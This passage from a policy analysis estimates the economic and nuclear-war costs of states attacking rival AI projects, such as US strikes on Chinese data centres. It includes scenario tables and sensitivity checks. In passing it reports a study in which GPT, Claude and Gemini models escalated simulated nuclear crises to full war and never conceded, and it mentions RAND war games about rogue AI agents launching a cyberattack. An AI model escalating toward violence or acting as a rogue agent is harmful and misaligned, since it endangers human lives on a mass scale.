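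Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush to deploy their AI. Cutting off chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it, which is broadly consistent with the compute model in the previous section. States sometimes attacked because the leading companies abroad were neglecting safety, so fear of losing control of AI can also lead to a strike.

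These findings can't supply a probability. They come from the memories of three facilitators, who did not publish a count of attacks. The game also gives players winning conditions and settles many outcomes with dice, and the players had nothing real at stake.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini played 21 simulated nuclear crises, and three (14%) ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen steps rated 950 and 725 on a scale where full war is 1,000, and a rule that simulates accidents raised them to full war. No model ever chose to make a concession. It would be a mistake to use 14% as the chance that human leaders would do the same. The two accidental wars are more instructive, because a leader who escalates can end up in a nuclear war without choosing one.

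Experiments with human officials and experts suggest more caution towards a strong opponent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran three war games on cyberattacks. According to its account, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the researchers expected players to choose a strong military response only after a high death toll. They also expected fear of rapid escalation to restrain players more against a near-equal such as China than against Iran. Players disagreed about whether the American public would need to see a sharp retaliation. One wanted a visible response, arguing that nobody would know about a cyber or covert one.

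In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND modeled the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but both sides chose sabotage. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike made the rivalry less stable. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigned, which would be different for a government that expected heavy losses from committing sabotage.

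### Assumptions the scenarios share

The costs are shares of one year's GDP. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund projections of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China.

A conventional war between the two costs the United States 10% of GDP and China 25%, based on RAND's 2016 ranges for a severe war lasting a year. Bloomberg's newer estimates, reported in Insurance Journal, are lower, at 6.6% and 11%. But Bloomberg assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland, and an American strike on Chinese data centres would break that assumption.

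I assume that one in twenty of these wars turns nuclear, as in the earlier calculation about prohibitive costs. The evidence for that fraction is very thin. Soviet and Chinese troops fought in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, all without using nuclear weapons, but three cases are too few to distinguish a one-in-twenty chance from a one-in-five chance. I put the cost of a nuclear war at 4,000% of GDP, which is about the value of preventing 100 million American deaths at the US government's figure of $13 million each. For China, the same 4,000% represents a war that kills the same share of its people.

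### The five scenarios

#### American sabotage that comes to light

China would most likely hack something in return, as Iran apparently did after Stuxnet. Once the story was public, Beijing would find it harder to stop there, for the reason the war-game player gave, and it could turn to the rare-earth controls that worked so well in October 2025. America's allies and non-aligned governments would probably do little, as they did after Stuxnet. Investors would be reacting to something that had happened months before.

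The middle outcome uses Bloomberg's scenario of heightened tension over Taiwan, in which the United States and China impose 25% tariffs on each other. It costs the United States 0.2% of GDP. Its probability here is 25%, because one of the three unclaimed attacks in the previous section (Stuxnet, al-Kibar and Nord Stream) led to apparent retaliation. None of the three led to war, but only Nord Stream had a nuclear-armed victim, so the 1% chance of war is a guess.

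Failed sabotage can also lead to something worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes leaders who turn to attacks on data centres when quieter methods falter, although it considers such attacks probably unnecessary. If sabotage led to an American missile strike one time in ten, its expected cost would roughly double, because it would include a tenth of the strike's expected cost, or about 2.3% of GDP.

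#### An American missile strike on Chinese data centres

China has promised to counterattack if anyone attacks it. The hopeful precedent is the conflict of May 2025, when India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days and then stopped. A worse outcome short of war would be China blockading Taiwan and seizing American property in China.

Delaney doubts that a lead in AI would protect the United States from the rival's response, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed, and the owner can keep command systems off any network a hacker could reach.

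Japan and South Korea might refuse the use of their bases, as Turkey did in 2003 and Spain in 2026. But no ally has ever imposed economic sanctions on the United States for using force, and the table allows for only light ones. Most non-aligned governments would condemn the strike and keep trading with both sides, as India kept trading with Russia.

The United States has less trade to lose with China than it had two years ago. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026), American imports of Chinese goods fell by 29.7% in 2025, to $308.4 billion, and by another 23% in the first half of 2026. The United States sold China $106.3 billion of goods and $57.2 billion of services in 2025, which together equal about 0.5% of American GDP. The mildest outcome would cost the United States that amount, assuming China stopped buying and American sellers found no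 other customers. China also holds $1.9 trillion of American securities, which it could sell, but at falling prices.

#### A Chinese attack on American AI abroad

The precedent is Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours but added no separate penalty for the data centres. China could veto a similar resolution, but that would not stop the host country and its partners from acting without the Security Council. China has one formal ally, North Korea, and Russia would probably at least refrain from criticism. Non-aligned countries would be less forgiving than they were over Ukraine if their own citizens worked at the site or their banks relied on it.

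Western governments could also freeze China's reserves. If they froze the same share as they did of Russia's, a little under half, that would be about $1.4 trillion, or 7% of China's GDP. The middle cost of 5% excludes this money because China might get it back. It is based instead on how far Russia's economy had fallen short of forecasts by late 2023, which probably makes it too high for China, whose much larger trade would help protect it. The middle outcome has a 40% chance, compared with 25% in the American case, because China lacks the dollar's protection. The mildest outcome is again Bloomberg's heightened tension scenario, which costs China 0.6%. The chance of war is 10%, the same as for an American strike on China, because the host may have a defence treaty with Washington but American soil would not have been hit.

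A strike on Taiwan's fabs would deprive China of chips as well, so even the best outcome costs it 8.9% of GDP, Bloomberg's figure for a blockade. The middle outcome costs it 11%, the figure from Bloomberg's war scenario, which mostly reflects lost trade and chips. Bloomberg models the market panic in that scenario on the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and warns that a real panic could be worse because so much of the stock market now depends on AI. South Korea and Japan would lose a larger share of GDP than the United States would, so they would be unlikely to stay neutral. The chance of war is 30%, close to one in three, the lower of Kennedy's estimates for the Cuban missile crisis. The chance could be lower, since Bloomberg does not treat American intervention as certain.

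#### A great power against a small, isolated state

Of the air attacks on nuclear sites at Osirak in 1981, al-Kibar in 2007 and in Iran in 2025 and 2026, three stayed contained and one turned into a long war. That gives a probability of about 70% for the mildest outcome, in which the attacker loses almost nothing, as in June 2025.

The middle outcome is a war like the one that began in 2026. It costs the attacker 0.2% of a year's GDP, assuming the United States lost the same 0.2 points of growth that the International Monetary Fund cut from its forecast for the world. The worst outcome is a war like the one in Iraq, for which Congress provided about $815 billion, or roughly 5% of a year's GDP at the time. The 5% probability of this outcome comes from the example in the first section. These figures are for the United States. Russia or China would be less protected from sanctions.

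#### The same strike by a coalition with a mandate

Allies reimbursed most of the cost of the authorised Gulf War of 1991, but they would pay much less for a war as long as the one in Iraq, so the cost of the worst outcome falls only from 5% to 4.5%. Non-aligned governments would have little reason to object to a strike the Council had voted for, and members of a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would have promised not to punish one another. For these two reasons, ten points of probability move from the middle outcome to the mildest.

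The chance of a long war stays at 5%, because a mandate does not change what the target can do. If the target were North Korea, it would matter far more than the sanctions. Suppose that a war with it turned nuclear one time in five and killed a million people. At $13 million each, that is about 41% of American GDP, and a 1% chance of it adds 0.4 points, more than everything else in the scenario. (Most of the dead would probably be South Korean, and an American government might not count them in full.)

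A mandate may not hold, either. In the few Intelligence Rising games where the players agreed to slow AI down or build it jointly, at least one of them usually cheated.

#### The results in one table

Each cell gives a cost as a share of the attacker's yearly GDP, with its probability in brackets. Probabilities in the war column include wars that turn nuclear. All figures are illustrative.

| Scenario | Low | Middle | High (war) | Chance of nuclear war | Expected cost without nuclear war | Expected cost with it |
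|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sabotage of a Chinese project | 0% (74%) | 0.2% (25%) | 10% (1%) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| American missiles on Chinese data centres | 0.5% (65%) | 6% (25%) | 10% (10%) | 0.5% | 2.8% | 22.8% |
| Chinese attack on American sites in a third country | 0.6% (50%) | 5% (40%) | 25% (10%) | 0.5% | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| Chinese attack on Taiwan's fabs | 8.9% (40%) | 11% (30%) | 25% (30%) | 1.5% | 14.0% | 74.0% |
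| Great power against a small state | 0% (70%) | 0.2% (25%) | 5% (5%) | None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Coalition with a mandate against a small state | 0% (80%) | 0.1% (15%) | 4.5% (5%) | None | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The mandate saves the United States almost nothing, because other countries would have imposed such small costs on it without one. It would be worth more to a smaller member of the coalition, which might face sanctions or lose trade if it acted alone. The choice of target matters far more. An American strike on China costs about nine times as much as one on a small state if the risk of nuclear war is excluded, and about 75 times as much if it is included.

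### The American strike in full

The middle outcome in this scenario costs the United States 6.2% of GDP, rounded to 6. A blockade of Taiwan accounts for 3.2%. American investors have $120.5 billion of direct investment in China and held $509.9 billion of Chinese securities in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and losing all of it would cost another 2%. Penalties from third countries add 1%, about what sanctions cost Russia between 2014 and 2018.

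| Outcome | Probability | Where the probability comes from | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 65% | What is left after the other three | 0.5% | 0.325 |
| Economic break | 25% | The one-in-four chance of a blockade assumed earlier | 6% | 1.5 |
| Conventional war | 9.5% | Twice the 5% in the first section's example, less the nuclear cases | 10% | 0.95 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | One in twenty of all wars | 4,000% | 20 |

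E(C) = (0.65 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 6) + (0.095 × 10) + (0.005 × 4,000) ≈ 22.8

The 10% chance of war is the number most open to challenge. The first section used 5% for an unnamed rival. China's doctrine of counterattack and its inability to undo the damage by backing down are reasons to go higher, though the much larger American nuclear arsenal is a reason to go lower.

### Changing one input at a time

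The next table changes one input and holds the others fixed. When the chance of war or of an economic break changes, the chance of the contained outcome changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Cheaper case | Total | Costlier case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wars that turn nuclear | 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 1 in 5 | 82.6% |
| Chance of war | 2% | 6.1% | 33%, Kennedy's lower figure | 70.8% |
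| Success | One strike is enough | 22.8% | Four strikes over twelve years | 73.8% |
| Secrecy | United States never admits it, and the chance of war halves | 12.3% | Open strike | 22.8% |
| Deaths | Few: chance of economic break 15%, war 8% | 18.0% | Many: 35% and 12% | 27.5% |
| Chip disruption | No blockade of Taiwan | 22.0% | Loss of Taiwan's chips costs 11% of GDP | 24.8% |
| Shared fear | No penalties from third countries | 22.5% | Penalties as heavy as Russia's after 2022 | 23.8% |

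The two inputs about military escalation affect the total most, and the next three matter mainly because they affect the chance of war. If deaths changed only the chance of an economic break, the total would stay between 22.2% and 23.3%. A missile strike could not really stay secret, so the secrecy row describes an attack that nobody admits even though everyone can guess what happened, as in Syria in 2007.

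Secrecy could also backfire. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players advised an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack. If Chinese leaders were unsure who had wrecked their data centres, they might retaliate against the wrong country, or suspect a wider attack and prepare for war.

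If each strike carries a 10% chance of war, four strikes carry about a 34% chance of at least one war. The compute model limits the delay from a single attack to three years, so a longer delay requires repeated strikes. The limit therefore has a large effect on the cost, as well as limiting the benefit.

Whether third countries share the attacker's fear has little effect on the expected cost here, partly because of the choice of target. If the fear were widespread enough for China to share it, China would probably have stopped as well. The likely target would then be a small state that had refused to stop, and striking it would cost 0.2% or 0.3%.

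The ranking changes if a government leaves nuclear war out of its estimate. Over the same ranges as in the table, the chance of war and the amount of chip disruption then each change the total by about 2.8 points, and four strikes instead of one add 2.2. Disruption to Taiwan's chips therefore matters about as much as the chance of war to an official who assumes that nobody will use nuclear weapons, but very little to one who includes that risk.

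### Where the average misleads

The expected cost of 22.8% is about $7.2 trillion, but none of the four outcomes would cost the United States that amount. In nine cases out of ten, the cost would be 6% or less. Nearly 90% of the average comes from the one case in 200 in which the country would suffer a catastrophe with no economic equivalent.

So the total is mostly the product of two numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of nuclear war were one in 1,000 rather than one in 200, the expected cost would fall from 22.8% to about 7%. If instead each death counted for half as much, it would fall to about 13%. A government that wanted a low or high total could get one by adjusting either number within a range that its own experts could not rule out.

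Averaging also gives the same value to a certain loss of 20% of a year's income and a one-in-200 chance of losing forty years' worth, though the two are very different. The United States recovered after losing about a quarter of its output between 1929 and 1933, but it is hard to say what recovery would mean after 100 million deaths.

The same problem affects the earlier rule for deciding whether to strike, which compares this expected cost with the expected loss from domination by the rival. If domination would cost 200% of a year's income, as in the earlier example, the strike makes sense when the probability of domination is above about 11%. If domination would be as bad as the nuclear war in the table, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and almost any worried government would put the probability higher than that. Comparing the expected costs then means comparing two tiny or unknowable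 probabilities of disaster, and a small error in either can reverse the answer.

It helps to separate ordinary costs from the risk of nuclear war. On these assumptions, American sabotage has an ordinary expected cost of 0.1% of GDP and a one-in-2,000 chance of nuclear war. A missile strike on China has an ordinary expected cost of 2.8% of GDP, about $900 billion, and a one-in-200 chance of nuclear war. A cabinet could then ask whether the extra delay from missiles was worth ten times the risk of nuclear war, a tradeoff that is not visible when both are combined into a single figure of 22.8% for the missile strike.
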